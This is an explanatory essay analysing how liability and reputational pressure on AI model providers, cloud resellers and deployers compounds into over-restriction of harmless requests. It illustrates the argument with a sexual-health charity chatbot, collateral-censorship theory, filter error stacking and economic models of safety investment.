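# How liability pressure amplifies into over-restriction along AI supply chains

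## The AI supply chain and what counts as over-restriction

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations between the training of an AI model and the person who uses it. Most businesses that offer an AI product don't train their own model. They buy access to a general-purpose model, which can answer questions or draft text on almost any subject, and build on it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used news articles, press releases and company blogs to trace these ties, starting from 36 large model developers and reaching about 9,700 organisations. In the paper's terms, an upstream organisation supplies something that a downstream organisation's AI work depends on.

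Any firm in the chain can refuse a request, filter it or cut off a customer. Any of them may also face a lawsuit, a fine or bad press over what a stranger does with the model, so a nervous firm may block more than it has to. When several firms in the chain are nervous, it is an open question whether their caution builds up on the way to the user, passes along unchanged, or shrinks because each firm relies on the others to do the checking. Older industries have had similar problems. Lawyers call it collateral censorship when an intermediary suppresses someone else's lawful speech to protect itself, and bank regulators call it de-risking when a bank drops whole classes of customers instead of judging each one.

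### Who is in the chain

A *model provider* trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A *reseller*, often a large cloud company, sells access to a model it did not train. A *deployer* puts the model into a product or service for end users. An *intermediary* is any firm between the source of the pressure and the end user. Resellers and deployers are usually intermediaries, and a model provider can be one too.

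In real supply chains, one company often plays several parts, as Cen and colleagues point out. OpenAI, for example, trains models, sells them to other businesses and runs its own chatbot. Terminology also varies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firms in the middle of the chain that adapt a model to a purpose. The EU's AI Act uses the same word for the organisation that the paper calls the "user".

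### A charity's chatbot

Suppose a sexual-health charity wants a chatbot to answer questions at night, when its phone line is closed. It hires a small software firm, which builds the bot on a model it buys through a cloud host. The host sells the model under an agreement with the company that trained it. Four organisations are then involved in every answer: the company that trained the model as provider, the cloud host as reseller, and the software firm and the charity as deployers.

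The example is invented, but similar bots exist. Australia's largest public sexual health clinic built one on Microsoft's cloud, as Latt, Aung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*. *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot* reports teenagers' views on Roo, a similar bot from a non-profit.

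The model provider knows the model best but knows the least about the charity, and may never see the conversations. On Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, model providers receive neither the prompts nor the answers, according to AWS's *Data retention* documentation. The provider can still train the model to decline certain requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that flag risky requests), write terms that bind everyone downstream, or withdraw the model. It also has a lot to lose, because a scandal in one product can damage a model that thousands of other products use.

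The cloud host handles every prompt, but how much it keeps depends on the model. AWS stores nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic. For Anthropic's more capable Claude Fable 5, it stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them. The host can also block content. The default setting described in Microsoft's *Configure content filters* blocks material rated medium severity or above in four categories: violence, hate, self-harm and sexual content. The sexual content filter is a hazard for a sexual-health charity. The host must also satisfy its own suppliers, since some model providers let Amazon sell their models only if Amazon carries out human review.

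The software firm can read whole conversations and writes the standing instructions that the model receives with each one. It can tighten those instructions, add a keyword filter or drop the charity as a client. Its largest risk may be losing its cloud account. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers are responsible for what their end users type, and AWS may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or doesn't reply to its enquiries. If the firm serves ten clients from one account, misuse by the charity's users could cut off service to the other nine.

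The charity understands its users best. It can take topics off the list, send people to a nurse or switch the bot off, and it stands to lose donors, grants and the trust of the people it serves. But it usually can't change a filter that belongs to a company two steps away in the supply chain. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) warned that small businesses at the end of a chain may lack the power or access to deal with every risk in the product they sell.

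*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this limit by modeling the chain as a graph in which each component depends on its ancestors. Control over a component is "dispersed" when its ancestors can change in a way that no adjustment to the component itself can reverse. For the charity, this means it can always add a block of its own but can lift another firm's block only if that firm offers a setting for it.

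### Where the pressure comes from

Four things might make these firms cautious. A user who follows bad advice might sue. A regulator might fine a firm or order it to stop. A newspaper might print a screenshot of an embarrassing answer. And a supplier might cut the firm off, which can happen within a day and doesn't require a court. *Liability pressure* is the expected cost to a firm of these outcomes when other people's conduct causes them.

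Legal liability, however, has limits that reputational risk does not. A claimant must show that the firm owed a duty and broke it, a statute may shield the firm, and a contract may shift the loss to someone else. But a lawful, accurate answer can still make a damaging headline. A promise from the cloud host to pay the charity's legal bills would not bring back donors who had already left.

Reputation can also push a firm to restrict less, so more publicity does not necessarily mean more blocking. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the company expected to block some benign requests at first and was working to improve the safeguards. Days later, the company acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

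### Over-restriction

*Over-restriction* means blocking lawful, harmless use when neither the law nor the supplier's rule requires it. Much of what firms block falls outside this definition. AWS blocks images that appear to show child sexual abuse to keep unlawful material out of circulation. Other blocks protect the user. *Trust-Centered Design and Feasibility Evaluation of an AI-Enabled Conversational Health Tool* describes SARHAchat, a sexual-health bot for rural young adults. When users report an assault or a mental health crisis, the bot tells them it cannot assess them and refers them to a clinician or a helpline.

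Over-restriction is harder to identify in borderline cases. SARHAchat's guardrails also flag concerns about emergency contraception and abortion. A referral helps someone who needs treatment tonight but may frustrate someone who only wanted to know how a pill works.

A firm can also over-restrict on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to block requests it knows are likely benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Blocking a harmless request in that margin is over-restriction but not necessarily a mistake, because the firm may have judged that preventing more harm justifies it.

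The definition applies to each firm separately. If the host's terms forbid the charity's bot to discuss abortion, and the software firm enforces that term exactly, only the host is over-restricting. The person asking gets a *false refusal*, meaning her harmless request goes unanswered, and she can't see which firm caused it.

### The test for amplification

A firm in the middle of the chain can do three things with a restriction it receives:

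- *Pass-through*: it enforces the restriction and adds nothing.
- *Amplification*: it restricts more than the rule it received requires.
- *Attenuation*: it restricts less than the rule requires, or leaves the work to another firm.

The test compares the requests a firm blocks with the requests covered by the rule it received. If they are the same, the firm passes the rule through unchanged. If the firm blocks requests the rule doesn't cover, it amplifies the rule, and if it allows requests the rule does cover, it attenuates the rule. A firm with an imprecise filter can do both. Amplification is over-restriction only where the extra blocked requests are lawful and harmless.

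AWS's handling of Fable 5 is an example of pass-through. Anthropic requires human review for the model, so AWS does not offer it to customers who refuse the review. AWS has committed to review content only for models whose providers require it, so it does not extend Anthropic's rule to the rest of its catalogue.

In the charity's case, suppose the model provider bans pornography but allows health information. The host passes this rule through with a filter that follows the same line. The software firm, worried about its account, adds a keyword list that blocks any message containing "sex" or "abortion". A user who asks whether antibiotics interfere with the contraceptive pill gets an answer, but one who asks how soon after sex to take a test does not. The firm has amplified the rule, and because the second question is harmless, it has also over-restricted. Attenuation would occur if the firm's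 contract also required the charity to check transcripts for attempts to produce pornography, and the charity never did because it trusted the host's filter.

The test needs a clear rule, and often the rule is vague. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) points to uncertainty over how AI companies' content policies treat abortion where it is a crime. If it is unclear whether the provider's ban on "illegal advice" covers a question about abortion pills, it is also unclear whether a software firm that blocks the question has gone beyond the ban. The result is then a range, from pass-through on a broad reading of the ban to amplification on a narrow one.

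An even harder case arises when a firm cannot carry out the rule precisely. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the order did not call for a general shutdown, but Anthropic shut out everyone, including Americans. Measured against the order's wording, this is amplification on a very large scale. But Anthropic said that the order took effect at once and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If so, only a full shutdown would have complied. The order's wording is still the better baseline for measuring what users lost, but it is fairer to judge the firm against the narrowest block it could have carried out.

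A positive result also does not establish the motive for a restriction. The Melbourne clinic that Latt and colleagues studied gave the same instructions and reference material to bots on two platforms. On Microsoft's platform, it turned on a setting, unavailable on the other, that confined the bot to that material. The confined bot could not answer 24 of 192 real questions from callers. Reviewers rated 69.3% of its answers to general sexual-health questions correct, compared with 90.1% for the other bot and 82.2% for ChatGPT with no preparation. The clinic chose the setting itself, so the test points to amplification. But restricting a health bot to vetted sources is ordinary clinical caution, and the clinic may not have been acting out of fear of a lawsuit.

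*Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women* (McGee, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice at the health-app company Flo Health. The company's chatbot declines to explain how doctors diagnose endometriosis because the topic lies outside the programme it accompanies. Its development team included four clinicians and three legal and compliance experts, and the rule alone doesn't show whether clinical or legal concerns led to it. Attributing the extra blocking to liability pressure would require evidence that it rises and falls with that pressure.

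### Why a rise in total restriction is not enough

One strict firm at the top of the supply chain can alone cause most of the refusals a user meets, so a high number of refusals does not by itself show that caution has accumulated along the chain.

Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, typed 500 consumer health questions into Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June 2026. They used Anthropic's own website, so no reseller or outside deployer was involved. The safety filter sent 243 of the questions (48.6%) to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and cut off another 21 answers partway. It diverted 23 of the 29 questions about reproduction and obstetrics (79.3%), though with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 90%. The filter sent "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" to the older model but not "Does a lump mean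 cancer?"

These figures are not refusal rates, because the researchers did not record whether the older model went on to answer. They also did not have anyone independently check that the questions were harmless, and the figures describe only the filter used during those four days. Still, they show how much a model provider can restrict a product before any intermediary has touched it. If the charity's bot had run on that model with that filter, an auditor at the chat window might have found that most questions about pregnancy were diverted, and might have blamed the software firm.

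A drop in total restriction can also mislead. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related diversions by about 85% across the company's products. A deployer whose bot became more helpful that week had not necessarily relaxed any of its own restrictions.

An example with invented figures illustrates the problem. Users send the charity's bot 1,000 harmless questions, and 200 go unanswered. The table shows two ways this could happen, assigning each unanswered question to the one organisation that stopped it. In both, the provider blocks on its own initiative, and no rule requires the firms downstream to add restrictions.

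| Organisation | One strict provider | Caution added at each step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model provider | 200 | 20 |
| Cloud host | 0 | 30 |
| Software firm | 0 | 50 |
| Charity | 0 | 100 |
| **Unanswered questions** | **200** | **200** |

Only the right-hand column contains amplification, and a user could not tell the two cases apart. Even counting blocked questions at each step can mislead, because rules pass down the chain while questions pass up it. The charity's filter checks each question first, and any question it blocks never reaches the software firm, the host or the model. In the right-hand case, a provider that looked only at its own logs would see 20 blocked questions and conclude that the chain was lenient. To separate the effects of the layers, a researcher has to send the same questions to the bare model, the model as the host sells it, and the finished product, and has to know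 what the rule from above required at each step.

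## Why a single intermediary restricts too much

A firm that blocks a harmless request loses a little business, and legal scholars have been explaining since the 1990s why it may block the request anyway. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) describes collateral censorship as what happens when the state targets one party, A, to control the speech of another, B. Balkin credits the term to the law professor Michael Meyerson, who used it in 1995. If A is a newspaper and B its reporter, this raises no special problem, because the newspaper has its own reasons to defend the article. A web host has no such stake in any one customer, so if it must block speakers like B or pay a fine, it will block when in doubt. Losing a few speakers barely affects its business, but repeated fines for what strangers write could ruin it.

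*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are standard examples. The law holds them liable because the wrongdoer needs something from them, such as a signature on the accounts. A host is useful to an enforcer for the same reason, since the wrongdoer needs its servers. But the host gains only a fee from serving an innocent customer, and that fee may be tiny.

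Fear of liability makes speakers censor themselves too, but Wu argues in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011) that intermediaries do a special harm because they suppress more than the original speaker would. People post for reputation, for revenge, to warn others or just to express themselves, and the host gets none of these benefits. Any advertising money it earns depends on the total volume of posts and hardly at all on any one of them. The host also knows less than the speaker. Someone who accuses a company of fraud knows what evidence she has, while the host sees only an accusation among thousands of other posts and has little time to check it. A whistleblower's true report can look exactly like libel to the host, so hosts take the most risk when they carry some of the most valuable speech.

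### The arithmetic of one item

Suppose a host earns $0.10 from an item and must pay $1,000 if the item turns out to be unlawful. The public as a whole, host included, values the item at $5, and an unlawful item does $1,000 of harm. The host gains by keeping the item only if the expected penalty is less than $0.10, so it removes anything with more than a 0.01% chance of being unlawful. The public would want removal only when the expected harm exceeds $5, which means a chance above 0.5%.

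The loss comes from removing items between those two thresholds. Suppose there are 1,000 items, each with a 0.1% risk of being unlawful, so on average one is. Keeping them all gives the public $5,000 of value and causes $1,000 of harm, a net gain of $4,000. But the host would earn $100 and pay $1,000, so it removes all of them.

The same numbers illustrate Wu's distinction between speakers and intermediaries. If the writer values posting at $1 and faces the same $1,000 liability, she will hold back anything with more than a 0.1% chance of incurring it. This is self-censorship, and it would happen even without a host. Collateral censorship is the additional loss when the host blocks posts she would have published, those with a risk between 0.01% and 0.1%.

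Now suppose that a reviewer can determine without error whether an item is lawful, for $2. The host can't earn more than $0.10 from the item, so it never pays for the review and removes the item instead. Review would be worth $2 to the public for any item with between about a 0.2% and a 60% risk of being unlawful. Given 100 items with a 10% risk, the host removes them all, although review would save the 90 that are lawful.

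Kreimer (2006) makes the same point about websites in *Censorship by Proxy*, arguing that dropping a marginal one is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer. He adds that a risk-averse firm may drop a customer even when the expected gain and loss are equal, as a kind of insurance. Cheap blocking tools also tend to be imprecise. In a Pennsylvania case in which Kreimer was one of the challengers' lawyers, the court found that internet providers had blocked about 1.2 million innocent websites while trying to disable 400 targeted addresses. Only one provider refused to act without a court order.

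The theory needs some adjustment for AI, because a model provider whose model writes the answer may be closer to a speaker than a web host is, and Wu would not give an intermediary's immunity to a firm that is really the speaker. But the firm's incentive to restrict too much depends on how much of the answer's value it collects, however the law classifies the firm. A company that sells an answer for a few cents collects very little of what the answer is worth to someone deciding whether to see a doctor.

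### Too many reports

An intermediary can also protect itself by reporting customers to the authorities. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), Takáts models a bank handling a transfer that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to examine the transfer, but the examination is imperfect, so a transfer that looks clean could still be dirty. The bank can then file a report, but a short report can't convey everything the bank knows. The government learns little beyond the fact that the bank filed one, and it decides how hard to investigate on that basis. If the government later prosecutes a transfer that the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it never fines the bank for reporting an honest customer.

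In an invented example that fits the model's equations, 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right nine times in ten, so the bank flags 90 of the laundering transfers and 90 of the 900 honest ones. Examining a transfer costs the bank $90, and filing a report costs it $50. When the bank reports only the transfers it flagged, the government does best by investigating hard enough to uncover the truth about 82% of reported transfers and 2% of the others.

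Ten launderers remain among the 820 transfers that the bank did not flag. If the bank leaves one of these transfers unreported, the chance of a fine is therefore 10/820 × 2%, or about 0.024%. Once the fine passes $205,000, the expected fine per transfer is more than the $50 cost of a report, so the bank reports every transfer.

| Fine for a missed launderer | What the bank does | Reports filed | Launderers caught, of 100 |
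|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Examines nothing | 0 | 16 |
| $55,000 to $205,000 | Reports the transfers it flagged | 180 | 74 |
| Above $205,000 | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 16 |

If the bank reports every transfer, one in ten reported transfers is dirty, the same share as among all transfers. The government therefore catches no more launderers than it would with no reports. Society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank has spent money on examinations and paperwork. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. He also finds, less intuitively, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more anyway, which already raises the bank's risk of a fine.

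Over-reporting and over-blocking have the same cause, a penalty for only one kind of mistake, but they do different damage. A customer whose bank reports her can still make her payment, but each extra report makes the others less informative to investigators. A block denies the user the service directly and doesn't make other blocks less effective. An AI company that flags conversations for human reviewers could have Takáts's over-reporting problem even if it refuses no requests.

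The evidence on over-reporting is mixed. Takáts notes that American banks' reports grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001, as fines rose, while money-laundering prosecutions fell from their 1999 peak. That fits his model, but prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) had better data in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*. They compared Italian banks before and after anti-laundering inspections and found that banks filed more reports as a result, and not only low-quality ones. The pressure on Italian banks may have been low to begin with, and in Takáts's model raising a low fine can produce useful reports.

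### Customers, fees and filters

A host could become more careful about what it removes for several reasons. One is that customers may leave a service that blocks too much, as the law professor Douglas Lichtman argued in work that Kreimer criticises. Suppose each removal carries a 1% chance of losing a customer worth $50. Removal then costs the host another $0.50, and its threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.06%. The threshold would reach the public's 0.5% only if each removal cost the host $4.90 in lost business. Kreimer doubts that customers exert nearly that much pressure. Students and employees often don't choose their internet provider. Users can't complain about omissions they don't notice, and those who do notice may find that a company one or two layers away made the block.

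Lichtman and Posner also suggested that intermediaries would charge risky customers more instead of dropping them. An extra $0.90 would make up the host's expected loss on an item with a 0.1% risk. Kreimer replies that a host can't price each item, so it would charge everyone in a risky group the same. Careful members would pay for the reckless ones and start to leave, which would raise the price for those who stayed. He also points out that a search engine that charges neither readers nor websites has no bill to add the fee to. AI firms that invoice business customers could add one, but they would still need a way to tell careful customers from careless ones.

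A host with a billion items can afford to hire reviewers, but it still loses $1.90 each time it spends $2 to keep an item that earns $0.10. Size helps more by making automation affordable. Spier and Van Loo (2025) cite automated monitoring as one reason why economics no longer justifies broadly shielding platforms from liability. If a flawless check cost one cent, the host would run it on nearly every doubtful item, and over-restriction would almost disappear.

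Filters make mistakes, and the host's threshold is so strict that a decent filter may not reduce over-restriction at all, though a more accurate one can reduce it a great deal. Suppose a filter correctly classifies nine in ten unlawful items and nine in ten lawful ones, and the host runs it on items that each have a 0.1% chance of being unlawful. An item that passes still has about a 0.011% chance of being unlawful, which is just above the host's threshold, so the host removes it anyway. With a filter that is right 99 times in 100, the host keeps the items that pass and wrongly removes one lawful item in 100.

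### Firms too poor to pay

The example so far assumes that the host can pay the $1,000. If it has only $20 to lose, it removes an item only when the risk exceeds 0.5%, which is also the public's threshold. If it has only $5 to lose, it keeps items with a risk of up to 2%, including many that the public would want removed. Economists call a firm that cannot pay the full damages "judgment proof". Spier (2023) summarises Steven Shavell's classic 1986 result that injurers who can escape liability take too little care and do too much of the risky activity.

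A firm's caution therefore doesn't rise steadily with the size of the possible damages, because it depends on how much the firm has to lose. A small software company might worry less about a million-dollar lawsuit than its cloud host does, because it has fewer assets. Having few assets protects it less against a supplier, which can end its future business even if it has nothing a court could seize.

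The usual remedy is to make a richer party liable too, as employers are for their employees. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a review of such rules, explains that this works best when the richer party can supervise the poorer one. If it can't, making it liable is unlikely to reduce accidents and may even make the poorer party less careful by reducing that party's expected liability. Kraakman also reports the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's warning that strict liability can lead a firm to monitor its staff less, because monitoring prevents some misconduct but also produces evidence against the firm. A host under strict liability might likewise prefer not to know what its customers are doing.

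### When liability helps

Liability also prevents harm, and the case for it is strongest where nobody else can be made to pay. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that sells access to its users to two kinds of firm, safe and harmful. Without liability, the platform has no reason to look for the harmful firms, since each one it removes is a paying customer. If harmful firms can pay in full for the damage they do, the law can hold them liable and doesn't need to hold the platform liable too. If they can't, platform liability helps. When harmful firms profit less from access than safe ones do, the platform may raise its price, which drives them out. When they profit more, it will spend money on finding and blocking them.

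Even in this model, full liability can be too much. Suppose a harmful advertiser makes $4 from each contact with a user, pays $1 of that to the platform, and does $6 of harm that it can't pay for. Blocking the contact leaves society $2 better off. But a platform liable for the whole $6 saves $5 by blocking it, because it loses only its $1 fee. The platform will therefore spend too much on detection. Liability of $3 would give it the right incentive. The same principle applies to the $20 host, which bears 2% of the harm and collects 2% of the value, and so blocks what the public would want blocked.

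Hua and Spier view liability more favourably than Kreimer or Wu largely because they assume a different kind of mistake. In their basic model, the platform's checks miss some harmful firms but never block a safe one, so too much liability wastes money on checks. They treat false positives as an extension. Kreimer and Wu have in mind a host that can't cheaply tell lawful speech from unlawful and loses almost nothing by wrongly removing lawful speech, so too much liability deprives the public of that speech. Which assumption better fits an AI filter is largely an empirical question, since it depends on how many harmless requests the filter stops for each harmful one.

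Whether platform liability helps also depends on market conditions. Hua and Spier find it unnecessary in a shop-like setting where buyers can see how carefully the platform checks sellers and bear all the harm themselves, because buyers will then pay less on a careless platform. In *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third‐Party Goods?*, sellers choose how much to spend on safety. Shifting liability to the platform gives them less reason to spend, and consumers can end up better or worse off. Consumers are more likely to benefit when the platform has weak market power or faces competition. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) puts the burden of proof on those who want to add gatekeeper liability, who must show that, together with direct liability for wrongdoers, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives.

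An intermediary can also pass on the cost of screening without blocking anything lawful. In *Platform Liability and Innovation*, Madio, Lefouili and Jeon study an online marketplace that becomes liable for goods that infringe other companies' intellectual property. Removing these goods should encourage the original brands to innovate. But if the marketplace raises its commission in response to the extra screening, the brands may innovate less than before. A count of wrongly blocked products would not show this effect.

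## Whether caution adds up along a chain: the models

The models in the last section contain a single intermediary. With several in a row, restriction can grow in three ways: filters make different mistakes, firms restrict more than their suppliers' rules require, and a supplier punishes a whole account for what one customer did. Economic models of the AI supply chain suggest the opposite, because they treat safety as expensive work that each firm would rather leave to another.

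### Stacked errors

Suppose a harmless question must get past several filters, any of which can stop it. If the filters' false-refusal rates are f₁ to fₙ and they err independently of one another, the total rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

If three filters each stop 3% of questions independently, together they stop 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%. If all three stop the same questions, the total stays at 3%. If the rates differ but the overlap is complete, the total equals the largest rate.

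Errors can add up along a chain even if no firm acts out of fear. If three firms each try to enforce the provider's rule exactly, but each firm's filter wrongly refuses 3% of harmless questions, the chain as a whole refuses 8.7% when the errors are independent. If liability pressure then leads each firm to tighten its filter until it refuses 5%, the total rises to 14.3%, an increase of more than five points from two extra points per firm. If the filters all refused the same questions, the total would rise by only two points.

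*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured how much models' errors overlap. It starts from the Fréchet bounds, which limit how often two events can coincide. Two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, and unless their errors are negatively correlated, they are both wrong at least as often as chance would produce. For pairs of models judging the same claims, the study found an error correlation of 0.25. If two filters that each err on 3% of requests had that correlation, at least one would err on 5.2%, compared with 5.9% if their errors were independent and 3% if they overlapped completely. Most of the increase from adding a second filter would remain. But those models were judging whether claims were true, and filters that sort requests into safe and unsafe may overlap more or less.

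The overlap between filters probably depends on who built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions are more alike when the models share a developer or base architecture, or when both are accurate. If the same holds for filters, caution should add up less in a chain where every firm buys its filter from the same company than in one where the filters come from different companies.

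The way a system combines its filters matters as much as their accuracy. *CivicShield* (2026) proposes a design for government chatbots with seven layers of defence. It calculates that the layers would wrongly refuse 7.8% of legitimate questions if each could block independently, a rate it calls unacceptable for a public service. In the proposed design, a flag from one layer only raises a risk score, and the estimate drops to about 2.6%. Both figures are based on error rates estimated largely from published research, not on a trial with real users.

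A simpler version shows why this works. Suppose three independent filters each wrongly flag 3% of harmless questions. If two must agree before a question is refused, the false-refusal rate is under 0.3%, compared with 3% for one filter alone. But this rule misses more harmful requests than letting any one filter refuse. If each filter catches 90% of harmful requests, the two-out-of-three rule catches 97.2%, while letting any one filter refuse catches 99.9%. A single company can make that tradeoff inside its own product. A provider, a cloud host and a deployer would have to share their scores to do it. Otherwise, each can still refuse a request on its own.

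The stacking formula also treats each firm's error rate as fixed. A firm that knows its supplier screens every request could relax its own filter, because the supplier will probably catch what it misses. A supplier could do the same if it trusted its customers' filters. If firms adjust this way, the combined error rate will grow more slowly than the formula implies, and may not grow at all.

### Safety margins

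A deployer that would lose its account for breaking a supplier's rules has a reason to be more cautious than the rules require, especially if it doesn't know exactly what they prohibit. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) works out the theory for vague legal standards such as "reasonable" care.

They find that uncertainty pushes a firm in two directions. A firm that exceeds the limit might escape a penalty, which encourages it to take less care. But taking more care also reduces the chance of being found in breach, which is valuable if even a slight breach brings a large penalty. The firm can therefore overcomply or undercomply. When the penalty starts at zero and rises only with the harm done beyond the limit, the firm has no incentive to overcomply and will only undercomply. Losing an account is close to the opposite kind of penalty, since a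 small breach can cost as much as a large one.

Suppose the questions that users might ask the sexual-health charity's bot are ranked from 0 to 100 by how explicit they are. The provider bans the most explicit ones. The cloud host thinks the ban starts somewhere between 80 and 100, with every point equally likely. Each extra point it allows earns it $1,000 a year, and losing the model would cost it $100,000. Above 80, each point adds five percentage points to the chance of losing the model, an expected cost of $5,000. So the host stops at 80, leaving a margin because the ban probably starts higher. If losing the model would cost only $10,000, each point would add just $500 in expected cost, and the host would allow everything.

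Suppose the ban really starts at 90, and the firms further down the chain face the same stakes and uncertainty. The software firm knows that the host's limit is around 80 but thinks it could be anywhere from 70 to 90, so it stops at 70. The charity, equally unsure about the software firm's limit, stops at 60. The bot's users therefore lose a third of the range that the provider permits.

The margins accumulate here because each firm measures from the limit of the supplier directly above it. If all three firms answered only to the provider and measured from its ban, each would stop at 80, and so would the bot. A clearer rule would also help, because nobody would need a margin if everyone knew that the ban started at 90.

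Safety margins also differ from stacked errors in what happens when one filter is removed or relaxed. When errors stack, removing any one filter lets some harmless questions through. When each firm sets a stricter limit than its supplier's, the charity's limit already covers everything the host blocks, so relaxing the host's filter changes nothing for users until the firms below notice and move their own limits.

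### Lost context

A supplier often can't tell which of a customer's users sent which request, so it may cut off the whole customer. *Safety checks*, part of OpenAI's guidance for developers, describes how the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high-risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If these requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model.

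This changes which clients are worth keeping for the charity's software firm, whose ten clients share one account. Say each client brings in $10,000 a year. Nine pose no risk, and the tenth has a 12% chance of misuse that would close the account. If the firm keeps all ten, it has a 12% chance of losing $100,000, so its expected income is $88,000. Dropping the tenth leaves a certain $90,000, so the firm drops that client despite an 88% chance that it would have caused no trouble.

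If the supplier could cut off the tenth client alone, keeping all ten would be worth $98,800, and the firm would keep them. The problem gets worse as the number of clients grows. With ten equally valuable clients, the firm drops anyone whose risk is above 10%, and with a hundred, the threshold falls to 1%. A very large reseller may be an exception, since a provider that depends on its sales will hesitate to cut it off.

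Suppliers have a partial remedy. OpenAI recommends that deployers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that represents one end user without revealing their identity. According to its *Safety best practices* guide, this reduces the chance that one user's misuse will disrupt service for the whole organisation. Under its safeguards against cyberattacks, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for only the affected user if the organisation sends identifiers, or for the entire organisation if it doesn't.

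Resellers can pass these codes along. Vercel routes requests to many models, and its documentation, *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, describes forwarding the codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including when an OpenAI or Anthropic model runs on another company's cloud. Even with these codes, OpenAI warns that an organisation can lose all its access after repeated violations. OpenAI also can't currently unblock a code, so a user blocked by mistake can't regain access under the same one.

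*OpenAI Access Blocked* (Nell, 2025), a post on a Microsoft support forum, gives a small example of the worry. Microsoft had temporarily blocked an entire Azure resource, the unit through which an application reaches the model, after Nell's team tested various prompts. Nell asked what had caused the block and how to prevent one in the live product. One post can't show how common such blocks are, or whether the team restricted its product afterwards.

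Distance causes a similar difficulty when the law holds a provider responsible for what others do with its model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that a provider is unlikely to foresee every change that downstream firms make. They warn that this responsibility may encourage providers to be overly restrictive, for instance by limiting modifications. They do not measure this risk, and they still expect such rules to be necessary.

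### Safety as shared work

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, start from a different problem. In their game, a provider and a deployer both contribute to the safety of one product, and each would like the other to do more. (They call the deployer a "domain specialist".)

The provider moves first. It brings safety to a level b₀, at a cost of c₀b₀². The deployer then raises safety to b₁, at a cost of c₁(b₁ − b₀)². Because the costs are squared, each further unit of safety costs more than the one before. Safer products sell better, so the product earns revenue of rb₁. The provider receives a share δ of it and the deployer receives the rest. Their profits are:

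- Provider: δrb₁ − c₀b₀²
- Deployer: (1 − δ)rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²

Either firm can walk away if it would make a loss, and then both earn nothing.

Solving the game starts with the last move, which is the deployer's. The deployer adds safety until the cost of one more unit, 2c₁(b₁ − b₀), equals the (1 − δ)r it brings in, so it adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁. This amount doesn't depend on b₀, so the provider can count on it, and each unit the provider supplies raises the final safety by a full unit. The provider stops where the gain and cost of one more unit are equal for it, at b₀ = δr/2c₀.

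When r = 4, c₀ = c₁ = 1 and the provider's share is fixed at one half, the provider supplies 1 unit of safety and the deployer adds 1, so the final level is 2. Revenue is 8. Each firm receives 4 and has a cost of 1, so it earns 3.

Now a regulator requires the deployer, and only the deployer, to reach a safety level of at least 1.8. If the provider supplies nothing, the deployer has to reach that level alone, which costs it 1.8², or 3.24, against revenue of 3.6. It still makes a profit of 0.36, so it complies. The provider earns 3.6 without spending anything, more than the 3 it earned before. Safety falls from 2 to 1.8 even though the regulator has introduced a minimum.

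| Floor on the deployer | Provider supplies | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |

With the floor, the deployer has to make up any safety the provider holds back, which would otherwise be lost to both firms. A floor of 1.4 is too low to tempt the provider to hold back, because it would earn only 2.8 by doing nothing. A floor of 2.2 raises safety, but the provider contributes only enough to keep the deployer from withdrawing. In this example, floors between 1.5 and 2 backfire.

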